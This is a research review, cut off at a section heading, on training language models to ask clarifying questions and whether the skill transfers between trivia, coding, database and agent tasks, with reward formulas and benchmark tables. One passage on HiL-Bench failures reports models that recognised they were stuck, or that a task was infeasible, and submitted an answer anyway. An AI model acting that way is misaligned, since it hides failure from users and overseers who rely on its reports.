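# Do language models trained to ask clarifying questions still ask them in unfamiliar kinds of task?

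## What is a clarifying question, and what would count as transfer?

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user, before or during a task, to get information the request left out or left unclear. Users often leave out such information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant. More than half lacked critical information, and the models studied asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases. Developers can train a model to ask more, but they usually train it on one kind of task, and users then give it other kinds. Transfer occurs when a change in behaviour learned on one kind of task also appears on a kind that was not in the training.

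The same kind of omission can look different from task to task. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, by Su and Cardie (2026), a user asks a chatbot "Who played Annie?", but different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In *ClarifyCoder*, by Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), a programmer wants a function that returns a list "with elements incremented by a number" but doesn't give the number. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), an analyst wants a count of "quick pit stops" from a database in which nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The chatbot could name all three actresses, and the programmer would probably notice a wrong increment on first running the code. A wrong threshold in the database query is harder to notice, because the query returns a plausible count whatever threshold the model picks.

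### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory requests

This report uses *underspecified* as the general term for a request that lacks information needed to do what the user wants. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), a study of coding models, defines a task description as ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, incomplete if it leaves some situations uncovered, and contradictory if some of its statements conflict.

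Wu and colleagues define R as the stated requirements, H as the set of programs that satisfy R, and H* as the set of programs the user would accept.

- A request is ambiguous if H* is a proper subset of H, so that some program meets every stated requirement and is still not what the user wanted.
- It is incomplete if there is a missing requirement which, added to R, narrows H down to H*. Every incomplete request is therefore ambiguous too.
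- It is contradictory if H is empty. An example would be a description that promises to add 1 to each element, next to a sample that turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5].

Other researchers classify unclear requests differently. *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks, separates requests with several readings, each leading to a complete answer, from requests that nobody could fulfil without the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an unclear goal ("help me work on this text") from a clear goal with missing details ("recommend a laptop", with no budget). These differences affect transfer. A model trained only on trivia questions with several readings has had no training on contradictions, which make up about a fifth of the gaps that Trinh and colleagues built into their coding and database tasks.

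### Three steps that can come apart

Asking well involves noticing that information is missing, choosing a question that would supply it, and using the answer. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured each of these separately in software repair. It tested agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a file editor or a database.

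A model can recognise that a request is unclear and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When the models were just given the questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

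A model can also recognize that a problem is incomplete without knowing what is missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a known number of facts from logic problems. The models mistook these problems for complete ones only 0.6% of the time. Yet with two facts missing, no model identified both in more than 40% of problems, and with three missing, no model identified all three in more than 20%. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports roughly the opposite weakness in reasoning models given incomplete mathematics problems. These models asked questions only about half the time, even when explicitly prompted to, but their questions were mostly about the missing information.

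A model also has to use the answer it gets. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished game of 20 Questions, and the models differed in how often they could name the object. In software repair, Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed Qwen 3 Coder getting the locations of the relevant files from the user and then searching the code for them anyway. It fixed 52% of the issues on which it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others. The two groups contain different issues, so the gap in success proves little, but the redundant search is plain in the transcripts.

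Each step can therefore transfer or fail separately. A model trained on trivia might notice that a database task is missing information but still be unable to tell which definition it lacks. If the model then fails the task, we can't tell from the failure alone which step went wrong.

### When asking pays

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering immediately based on the more likely reading is worth 0.6 on average. Asking a question that settles which reading is meant leads to a right answer, worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost by taking up the user's time and attention. Asking is therefore better when c is below 0.4.

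Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let b(θ) be the probability the model assigns to each possible intention θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a if θ is what the user meant. The value of acting now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An answer y to question q changes the probabilities from b to b_y. The value of the question is the expected improvement,

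VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

and the model should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c. In the example VoI is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), on how uncertainty and cost govern clarification in communication, uses the name expected regret for the same quantity: what the best available action stands to lose compared with full information.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a question under this rule. If both readings called for the same action, VoI would be zero however unsure the model was. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question has no positive information value if its answer would change nothing downstream.

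Stakes matter as well. If the model has confidence p in its best reading and a right answer is worth U, a question that settles the matter pays when p is below 1 − c/U. Dong and colleagues set the worth of a correct guess in an animal game at 1 and that of a correct medical diagnosis at 10. With c at 0.05, the simple formula puts the threshold at 95% confidence for the animal and 99.5% for the diagnosis. Their experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash show how far the best policy moves with cost. When a question cost 0.01, the best of the simple strategies was to keep asking until 90% confident. At 0.10 it was to stop at 50%, and at 0.20 never to ask at all. (Their own method, which estimates VoI directly, beat the simple strategies at low costs and lost to the best of them at those two higher ones.)

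Whether to ask also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction reduces the value of the result by k, with nothing else lost. Acting first is then worth 1 − 0.4k, and asking is better only if c is below 0.4k. If a correction loses no more value than a question does, the model should just act. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) bases a method on this kind of calculation. In tests on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, the method asked less once corrections became possible, while every rival method asked more.

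*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the drawbacks of asking a question in longer work include interruption and delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds the case of several tasks that share one human. A question about one task then uses attention that another may need, though the agent can do other work while it waits.

So the right threshold for asking differs between tasks, and a model that used the same threshold for trivia and software repair would ask too often or too rarely in at least one of them. Successful transfer therefore cannot simply mean asking equally often in every task.

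### Measuring whether a model asks well

The ask rate is the share of underspecified requests on which the model asks a question. The false-ask rate is the share of fully specified requests on which it asks one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the ask rate and the share of fully specified requests on which the model doesn't ask. A model that always asks or never asks scores 50%.

The table applies this formula to published rates. The prompt for the software-repair models strongly encouraged questions. The rates for Qwen3.5-27B come from everyday requests, which were cut to a few words to measure the ask rate and left complete to measure the false-ask rate.

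| Model | Ask rate | False-ask rate | Balanced accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% | 89.5% | Vijayvargiya and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% | 50.5% | Vijayvargiya and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 50% | Vijayvargiya and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no special prompt | 2.0% | 1.6% | 50.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 52.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

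A high ask rate, or a large rise in it, is weak evidence of transfer by itself. Llama has the highest ask rate of the five models but is almost unable to distinguish a vague issue from a complete one. The prompt given to Qwen3.5-27B raised its ask rate more than twentyfold but barely changed its balanced accuracy.

These rates treat each request as a single yes-or-no decision. Long tasks may hide several gaps, and there it also matters how many the model finds and how many questions it spends. Trinh and colleagues, whose benchmark is usually written HiL-Bench, call each gap a blocker: a piece of information removed, blurred or contradicted so that the agent cannot complete the task without asking. Precision is the share of the model's questions that hit a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers the model asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

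Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and uncovers four of them. Its recall is 80%, but only 4 of its 50 questions uncovered a blocker, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44%. If the agent had found the same four blockers with six questions, its Ask-F1 would have been about 73%.

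Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so Ask-F1 doesn't measure the false-ask rate on complete requests. It also weights precision and recall equally, however burdensome a question is. Zhang and colleagues report a different metric, also called "Ask F1", that scores only the decision to ask or answer. That version can give a high score to a model that always asks. In Su and Cardie's sample of 1,000 trivia questions, 575 were ambiguous, so a model that asked about all 1,000 would score 73% on it.

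The remaining measure is task success, often given as pass@3, the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of three attempts. Users care about task success, but it depends on general ability and luck as well as on asking. Huang and colleagues found that a mid-sized model answered roughly 60 to 70% of cases in an existing medical benchmark correctly from the incomplete information alone. They therefore also record whether the facts a model gathered were enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

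### What changes between training and test

Developers train models to ask clarifying questions in a few standard ways. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer pairs requests with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more likely. For an underspecified request, the good response is a question. Preference training uses two responses to the same request, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In practice conversations, the model's questions are usually answered by a simulated user, a second language model that has the information hidden from the model being trained. An agent also needs a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and runs its steps.

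A new kind of task can differ from the training in at least five ways:

- The subject matter may change, say from trivia to medicine.
- So may the form of the output, which can be a sentence, a program, a database query or a set of edited files.
- The gap may show in the prompt or only during the work. Trinh and colleagues tested this on database tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. A model trained to inspect the prompt and then get on with the job has had no practice at stopping halfway.
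- The model may put its question as ordinary text in a conversation or through a tool call, a formatted command that the harness passes on.
- The one who answers may be a person or a program, and programs follow different conventions. The simulated user of Vijayvargiya and colleagues admits when it lacks a detail, whereas the one in HiL-Bench returns a fixed "irrelevant question" to anything that misses a blocker.

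The price of a question and the cost of a mistake can change along with any of these.

Evidence of transfer therefore needs a kind of task absent from the training, preferably tested zero-shot, which means without any training or worked examples for that task. It also needs a comparison with the same model before training, in the same harness. An untrained model with a prompt that encourages questions is a useful second comparison, because a prompt alone can raise the ask rate considerably. If the ask rate and the false-ask rate rise together on the new task, the model has carried over a readiness to ask. If the ask rate rises, the false-ask rate stays low and the questions address the missing information, it has more likely carried over some ability to notice what is missing. The result deserves more weight the more the new task differs from the training, since a test that changes the subject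 but keeps the same tool and simulated user is much easier than one that changes all five.

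## How are language models trained to ask?

Developers usually finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning based on human rankings. Raters read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. Developers then train a reward model to predict these rankings and use its scores as the reward. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this procedure discourages questions because raters see the question but not the better answer it would have led to, so it seems incomplete next to a full answer, even one based on a guess.

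Suppose again that 60% of users who make a request mean one thing by it and 40% mean another. If ten raters judge only the next reply, a direct answer based on the more common meaning gives six of them what they wanted and a question gives it to none, so the direct answer is rated higher. If the conversation runs for one more exchange and the model uses the user's answer correctly, the question satisfies all ten.

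Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) explain in *COLLABLLM* that ordinary training raises the score of each reply on its own, given the conversation so far, while the user cares about how well the whole conversation serves their goal. High scores on every reply don't guarantee that the conversation serves that goal well.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Zhang, Knox and Choi took an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and used it to pick the better of several clarifying questions. Training on its choices improved the final answers of one small model but barely changed those of two others. So the reward model was poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones, but the test didn't compare questions with direct answers.

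Wu, Galley and colleagues give one hand-picked example in which the choice of reward reverses the ranking of two replies. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library, but doesn't say which splitting method to use or whether to clean the text first. Reply A is code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B asks about the method, error handling and installation. A judge model that rated the helpfulness of the single reply scored A higher. An automatic test of the code gave both replies zero, since A's code was wrong and B contained none. A reward that took the next two or three turns into account was much higher for B than for A.

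### Scoring a question by what follows it

In 2024 three groups found ways to put the consequences of a question into the training data. The earliest was *STaR-GATE* (2024), by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues. Their simulated users have different personas, so that the same open-ended request calls for a different response from one user to the next. A good question is one whose answer makes the right response easier for the model to produce. In the form in which Zhang, Knox and Choi later implemented the idea, the score is

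score(q) = Σᵢ p(yᵢ | x, q, aᵢ),

where x is the request, aᵢ is user i's answer to question q, yᵢ is the response that suits user i, and p is the probability the model gives to that response. Andukuri and colleagues filtered out the weak questions and fine-tuned the model on the rest. This works for open-ended requests, which have no single correct response to check against. Its drawback is that the model only ever imitates good questions and gets no signal from bad ones. *TO-GATE* (2025), a later method for the same kind of task, adds contrastive learning, which penalises ineffective questions, and a separate component that summarises what the user has revealed.

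Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, trained on contrasts from the start. Their method, ACT, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Given a conversation h, a better reply w and a worse reply l, DPO minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(w | h) / π₀(w | h)] − β log [π(l | h) / π₀(l | h)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original. The loss falls as w becomes more likely and l less likely, relative to the original model.

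ACT starts from conversations in which each turn of the assistant carries a label, "clarify" or "answer". It then proceeds as follows.

1. For each turn, take the recorded reply as the better one. Have a large model (Gemini Ultra 1.0) write a worse one that takes the opposite action, such as a guess where the recorded reply was a question.
2. During training, let the model write its own reply to the same turn.
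3. If that reply takes the wrong action, use it as the worse reply in the pair.
4. If it takes the right action, continue the conversation with a simulated user until the model answers. Use the result as the better reply if the final answer is good enough, and as the worse one if not.
5. Update the model with the DPO loss.

The simulated continuation matters most when data are scarce. With 50 conversations about financial tables, ACT chose the right action 91.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs. With 250 conversations, the figures were 94.8% and 93.5%. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to reading comprehension and database requests. For the database requests, they made a new dataset, AmbigSQL, by altering clear queries. The need for labels limits ACT, because somebody has to decide in advance which turns call for a question. The later methods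 described below learn from simulated conversations or lists of missing facts instead of recorded actions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi dispensed with the labels too. They used trivia questions with several annotated answers and treated each distinct answer as a user who had that answer in mind. For every trivia question, the model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulator then answers each clarifying question on behalf of each user, and a second model gives a final answer. With k users, the score of a clarifying question is

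score(q) = (1/k) Σᵢ match(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the final answer for user i, yᵢ is the answer that user wanted, and match is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The direct answer gets the same kind of score, with one ŷ for everybody. Ties go to the direct answer. DPO then trains the model on the resulting rankings.

This is close to the value-of-information rule with c, the penalty for asking, set just above zero, which means asking whenever it raises the expected score at all. The difference is that each distinct answer counts as one user, so a reading that 90% of people intend has the same weight as one that 10% intend. If a trivia question has three distinct annotated answers, a direct answer can score at most one third, however obvious the intended reading is, so the labels lean towards asking.

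They also reward asking when the request is unambiguous. Models trained always to ask gave better final answers even to trivia questions with only one correct answer, possibly because the simulated user has the answer and reveals part of it. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer word for word, but this filter would miss hints. When the researchers trained a Llama 2 model to choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. A model trained this way may have learned to ask when it can't answer correctly rather than when the request is unclear.

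Zhang, Knox and Choi presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It covers at most one question per conversation, and they proposed extending the idea to longer exchanges, among other directions.

### CollabLLM: the expected value of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues estimate how a reply affects the several turns after it. They define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply m as

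MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h, m, f | g) ],

where f is the rest of the conversation and E is the average over the ways it might go. The training software obtains this average by simulation. It adds the reply to the conversation, lets a simulated user and the model continue for up to two more turns, does this three times and averages the scores. The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, which knows the goal.

The score of a whole conversation has three parts:

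R*(t | g) = S(t, g) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J(t).

S measures success at the task. For document writing it is the text's similarity to a target article, for coding whether the program passes its tests, and for mathematics whether the final answer is right. The second part subtracts a penalty for length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and scaled by λ. J is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives for qualities such as engagement.

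The penalty for a question therefore depends only on the text it adds. In the coding and mathematics tasks λ is 0.0005, so 60 tokens of question and answer add a penalty of 0.03. After 2,000 tokens, further questions add no penalty. In document writing λ is 0.0001 and the limit is 10,000 tokens. The judge's mark favours questions, because the interactivity rubric published by Wu, Galley and colleagues gives its highest mark to an assistant that asks all relevant questions. A question can thus earn credit through J before it has improved the result.

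They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 simulated conversations for each of the three tasks. In the simplest version, the model imitates the replies with the highest reward. Another version uses DPO to compare high-scoring and low-scoring replies to the same message. Two further versions continue the training online, with new conversations simulated from the model's current replies. On document writing, rewards that took later turns into account led to better texts, shorter conversations and more interaction than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included the same length penalty and the same judge. The benefit therefore seems to come from considering later turns, not merely from rewarding more qualities.

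The simulated user's instructions for document writing tell it to save effort and to make vague or incomplete demands early on, such as "Please generate an essay on climate change." A model trained with such users receives few opening messages that are already clear and complete.

### HiL-Bench: points for finding a blocker

Trinh and colleagues train an agent for software repair or database queries, and they score its questions directly. Ask-F1, the measure they use for testing, makes an awkward reward because it yields a single number at the end of a long task. They split it into two parts. Each question q immediately earns

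r(q) = +0.3 if it hits a blocker, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a resolved blocker.

At the end the agent also receives the share of blockers it found, so that the total is

R = Σ r(q) + (blockers found / blockers in the task).

In the earlier example of a task with five blockers, the agent that found four of them with 50 questions gets 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6. An agent that found the same four with six questions would get 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8, and one that asked nothing would get 0.

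The penalty for a wasted question is nonetheless mild. If a task has n blockers and a question has probability p of hitting a new one, asking it raises the expected reward when

p (0.3 + 1/n) > 0.1 (1 − p), which means p > 0.1 / (0.4 + 1/n).

Tasks in HiL-Bench have three to five blockers, which puts this threshold between about 14% and 17%. An agent that maximised the reward would keep asking as long as roughly one question in six was likely to succeed, though a human colleague might not accept that many misses. Trinh and colleagues chose the unequal amounts to encourage the agent to try out questions.

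Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct plays the user and also decides which questions address a blocker. It credits each question with at most one blocker and rejects questions that are too broad, which trains the agent to ask narrow questions about one gap at a time. The reward does not depend on solving the task, so an agent that finds every blocker and then writes a faulty query loses no reward. This omission does little harm within HiL-Bench, because no task there can be solved while a blocker remains unresolved.

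The researchers trained Qwen3 32B with this reward on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 software tasks.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes another reward for software tasks that needs no task outcome. It scores a set of questions with four numbers and averages them:

r = 0.25 (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

Non-redundancy is high when the issue doesn't already answer the questions. Diversity is low when the questions resemble those asked about other issues, which discourages a stock list that would fit any request. Answerability measures whether a user who knew the full issue could reply. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information whose absence most reduced task success in an earlier experiment. Task success therefore affects the reward through these weights, which are set in advance, so the software can compute the reward without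 running the repair.

### PPP: success minus the user's effort

A reward for task success alone treats the user's time as free. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, add a price that depends on how hard a question is to answer. Their method, PPP, trains agents for software work and for web research with the reward

R = R_success + R_effort + R_preference.

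In the software task, the agent must list the functions that need changing, and R_success is the overlap between its list and the correct one. In web research, R_success depends on whether the final answer is right.

R_effort depends on a simulated user who has the full version of a request that the agent sees only in shortened form. The software issues, for example, are cut from 194 words to 11 on average. If the full request contains the answer to a question, the question counts as low-effort. If it doesn't, and the user can only reply "I don't know", the question counts as medium-effort and carries a penalty of 0.1. A question that would require the user to read code or documentation is high-effort and carries a penalty of 0.5. If all the agent's questions are low-effort, it gets a bonus of 0.05.

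R_preference scores whether the agent follows a particular user's preferences about questions. Some simulated users accept only short questions, some accept only multiple-choice ones, and some want no questions at all. An agent earns 0.05 for following the user's preference and loses a full point if it asks a question of a user who wants none.

The penalties and bonus have a large effect on the agent's questions. In preliminary runs without either, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half of them were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. With the bonus as well, the agent asked 1.10 questions, 93% of them good. The final agent was also about as accurate as one trained on success alone, so the penalties and bonus discouraged wasteful questions without much loss of useful ones.

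Sun and colleagues train with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same request. The model makes eight attempts, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Before the comparison, PPP clips each reward to the range from 0 to 1, so the bonus cannot raise the score of a perfect answer and penalties cannot lower the score of a complete failure. The penalty for asking a question therefore has an effect mainly when the agent has at least partly succeeded.

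### DialogGRPO: information now and value later

CollabLLM's simulations require a lot of computation because, in online training, a second model has to play the user at every step. A reward given only at the end of a conversation is also hard to learn from, because it doesn't show which of several questions helped. Zhang, Bao and colleagues address both problems in DialogGRPO by simulating the conversations once, before training begins.

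They start with complete requests from a commercial assistant, list the pieces of information in each, and then remove some. For example, a request to recommend a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, with a private room and a budget of $120 a head, becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food". This removes five pieces: the four details and the fact that the user wants a recommendation.

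From there the software builds a map of possible conversations. Each point on the map is a state, the set of pieces the model has. At each state a stronger model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. An answer that reveals a new piece leads to a new state. The software merges routes that reach the same state. A route ends when no pieces are missing, a classifier labels the information sufficient, or the route reaches a maximum length.

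Each question e then gets the reward

R(e) = Q(e) + α min(n, δ).

The second term, the immediate gain, is the number n of new pieces of information that the question revealed, capped at δ and weighted by α. Q(e) estimates later value by averaging F1 − λL over several continuations sampled from the new state. Here L is the number of further turns, λ is a penalty per turn, and F1 measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions. A question that reveals nothing gets the average Q of the questions at that state, minus λ.

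In the restaurant example, "Which area, and what is the occasion?" earns 2α, if the cap allows it, because the simulated user answers both halves and so reveals two pieces of information. HiL-Bench would credit such a question with one blocker at most. Although both rewards are meant to teach a model to ask well, the first therefore trains it to combine questions, while HiL-Bench's trains it to ask them separately.

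Removing the Q term from DialogGRPO made the final answers cover less of what the user wanted, because the model favoured questions with an immediate benefit. Removing the immediate-gain term instead made each question recover less information.

In the last step, the software trains the model on the questions available at each state. For each question e, it subtracts the group's average reward from e's reward and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards to get A(e). The model then learns to reproduce e with weight exp(A(e)/β). If β is 1, a question with an average reward has a weight of 1, one whose reward is one unit of spread above average has a weight of 2.7, and one whose reward is a unit below has a weight of 0.37.

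All these weights are positive, so the method is a form of imitation in which better questions count for more. Zhang, Bao and colleagues argue that it is not a copy of GLM-5.1, since the training signal comes from comparing questions. But their results suggest that much of the increase in asking comes from imitation. Plain fine-tuning on the best routes raised the ask rate on the vaguest requests from 2.0% to 85.6%, and DialogGRPO brought it to 91.2%. GLM-5.1 is also given the missing information when it writes its questions, so they are better targeted than a model could manage without it.

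The positive weights also conflict with the researchers' explanation for the trained model's low false-ask rate, 5.2%. They say the comparison suppresses asking when every available question is about equally useless. But in that case A(e) is zero for every question and each has a weight of 1, so the published formula would still train the model to ask them. The low rate probably comes from some other part of the training or from the original model's strong tendency to answer.

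### One request under two rewards

Suppose an agent is asked, as in the earlier example, to count "quick pit stops", and only the threshold for "quick" is missing. HiL-Bench's reward and PPP's reward rank the agent's options quite differently. In the table, PPP's measure of success is assumed to be 1 for a correct count and 0 for a wrong one, and this user is assumed to have no preferences about questions.

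| What the agent does | HiL-Bench reward | PPP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the threshold wrongly | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses the threshold correctly and gets the right count | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for the threshold and gets the right count | 1.3 | 1 (1.05 before clipping) |
| Asks for the threshold and then writes a faulty query | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Asks for the threshold and four things the user doesn't know, and gets the right count | 0.9 | 0.6 |

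Both rewards are higher for a single targeted question than for a guess that is likely to be wrong. PPP scores a correct guess as highly as the targeted question and well above scattershot questions, whereas HiL-Bench scores it below both. This difference hardly matters on HiL-Bench's tasks, because the designers chose blockers that nobody could guess. It could matter on ordinary work, where a sensible default is often right and the user would rather not be asked.

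The fourth row shows the opposite weakness. Under PPP, an agent that asks the right question but then makes a mistake in the query earns almost no reward, so a model with weak database skills would have little incentive to ask. HiL-Bench's reward completely separates skill at asking from skill at writing queries.

### Differences that bear on transfer

The four recent rewards differ in what they need from the task, whether the training includes complete requests, and how much they subtract when the model asks a question.

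| Method | What the reward needs from the task | Complete requests in training | Price of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | A score for the finished document, program or solution | Few, since simulated users tend to start vague | The length of the added text, up to a limit |
| HiL-Bench | A list of blockers, with no score for the finished work | None | 0.1 for a miss; a hit earns 0.3 |
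| PPP | A score for the finished work, and the full request | 1 in 13 | 0.1 or 0.5 for harder questions; none for easy ones |
| DialogGRPO | A list of the information the user wanted | Comparisons only where something is still missing | A fixed amount per turn |

Scoring the finished work has the advantage of reflecting whether the model used the answer it got, but the score also depends on skills other than asking. A model can raise its CollabLLM reward by writing better code while asking exactly as before, and better coding won't help in a conversation about restaurants. HiL-Bench's reward changes only with the questions, so if training on it improves performance on another kind of task, the improvement is more likely to be in asking. However, annotators have to write out every blocker in advance, and the model doesn't learn from the reward which gaps are worth interrupting the user about.

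A model can learn that it sometimes shouldn't ask any questions only if its training includes complete requests. HiL-Bench's training set has none, and every task in it rewards at least three questions. A model could score well there by learning that tasks always have something missing, and it would then ask on complete tasks too. ACT avoids this problem by including turns labelled "answer". PPP includes one precise prompt for every twelve vague ones, and its agent kept a low ask rate on precise prompts. The effort penalty cannot fully explain that low rate, because Sun and colleagues classify a question already answered in the prompt as low-effort, and low-effort questions carry no penalty.

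Training needs some penalty for asking, because a model can succeed at a task and still ask poor questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that deducts points for poor questions, found that Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 often identified what the user meant but lost much of their reward to these deductions. GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did well on both measures.

However, a model trained with a fixed penalty for each question has no reason to change how often it asks when it moves to a task where questions are more or less burdensome. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that how often their model asks depends on the reward settings, and that developers should adjust these for each application. PPP comes closest to varying the penalty, since its simulated users differ in how many questions they welcome and the agent has to adapt to each of them.

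## Do the same models ask equally well in different kinds of task?

If asking clarifying questions were one general ability, models that ask well about databases should also ask well about software, and models should rank in roughly the same order on both. Benchmarks of general-purpose models can test this in models that haven't been specially trained to ask. Most of these benchmarks cover a single kind of task, and they differ in harness, prompt and scoring, so their results are only loosely comparable. HiL-Bench is the best place to start because it tests the same models on two kinds of task with the same question tool and metric.

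### HiL-Bench: databases and software

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, released HiL-Bench in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair jobs in large codebases, and half come from BIRD, a set of questions that an agent answers by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. Annotators altered every task to contain three to five blockers, 1,131 in all. For example, one software task requires a deprecation warning but leaves out the version number to put in it. One database task is about "overcrowded" schools, but neither the request nor the database defines that term.

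The agent is instructed to use its ask_human tool when it can't resolve something from its environment. A Llama judge behind the tool decides whether to accept each question. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the judge accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

A blocker had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have exactly one answer, which the agent could neither guess nor find by searching. This ruled out details such as the number of retries, because an experienced developer would guess three. Each task then had to pass two automatic checks. The reference models could succeed no more than 5% of the time without the tool, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given all the answers in advance.

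The table gives the results for ten models.

| Model | Ask-F1, databases | Ask-F1, software | Pass@3, databases | Pass@3, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 48% | 27% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 30% | 39% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52% | 22% | 29% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51% | 31% | 39% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 41% | 35% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 36% | 17% | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 29% | 33% | 9% |
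| MiniMax M2.5 | 28% | 3% | 14% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22% | 33% | 5% | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22% | 23% | 9% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 asked better than GPT-5.4 on databases, with an Ask-F1 of 57.5% against 32.1%, but worse on software, with 29.9% against 35.6%. GPT-5.5 came first in both, which is some evidence that the two kinds of task draw partly on the same ability. But the rank correlation between the models' Ask-F1 scores on the two kinds of task is only about 0.35 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and with ten models chance could easily produce a figure of that size. The correlations for precision and for recall are a little higher, at about 0.55 each.

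The number of questions varied less between database and software tasks than their quality did. Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task and 4.7 per software task, but 54% of its database questions uncovered a blocker, compared with 26% of its software questions. It uncovered about 2.4 of the four blockers in an average database task but only 1.2 of the three or four in an average software task. GPT-5.4 also asked about as many questions in both, 1.7 per database task and 1.8 per software task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per database task and only 2.7 per software task.

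Trinh and colleagues think that gaps are harder to detect in software tasks because these rely on general engineering practice, which models have learned well, so a model fills the gap with the common pattern. In a database task, a term like "overcrowded" has no standard meaning, which makes the gap easier to detect. This is plausible, but the two halves of the benchmark differ in other ways. For example, contradictions make up 31% of the software blockers and 13% of the database ones, and the software tasks are harder for most models even with complete information.

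The researchers also argue that poor asking comes from the model rather than the task, because each family of models fails in its own way. They had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. On database tasks, the GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck, or even stated that the task was infeasible, but submitted something anyway. The results on software tasks support the argument less well. The models' failures looked more alike on these tasks, and a manual review of runs submitted despite evidence of failure found none in which a model called the task infeasible. Access to ask_human made Gemini much less likely to stall on database tasks, but not on software tasks.

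### Gaps that appear only during the work

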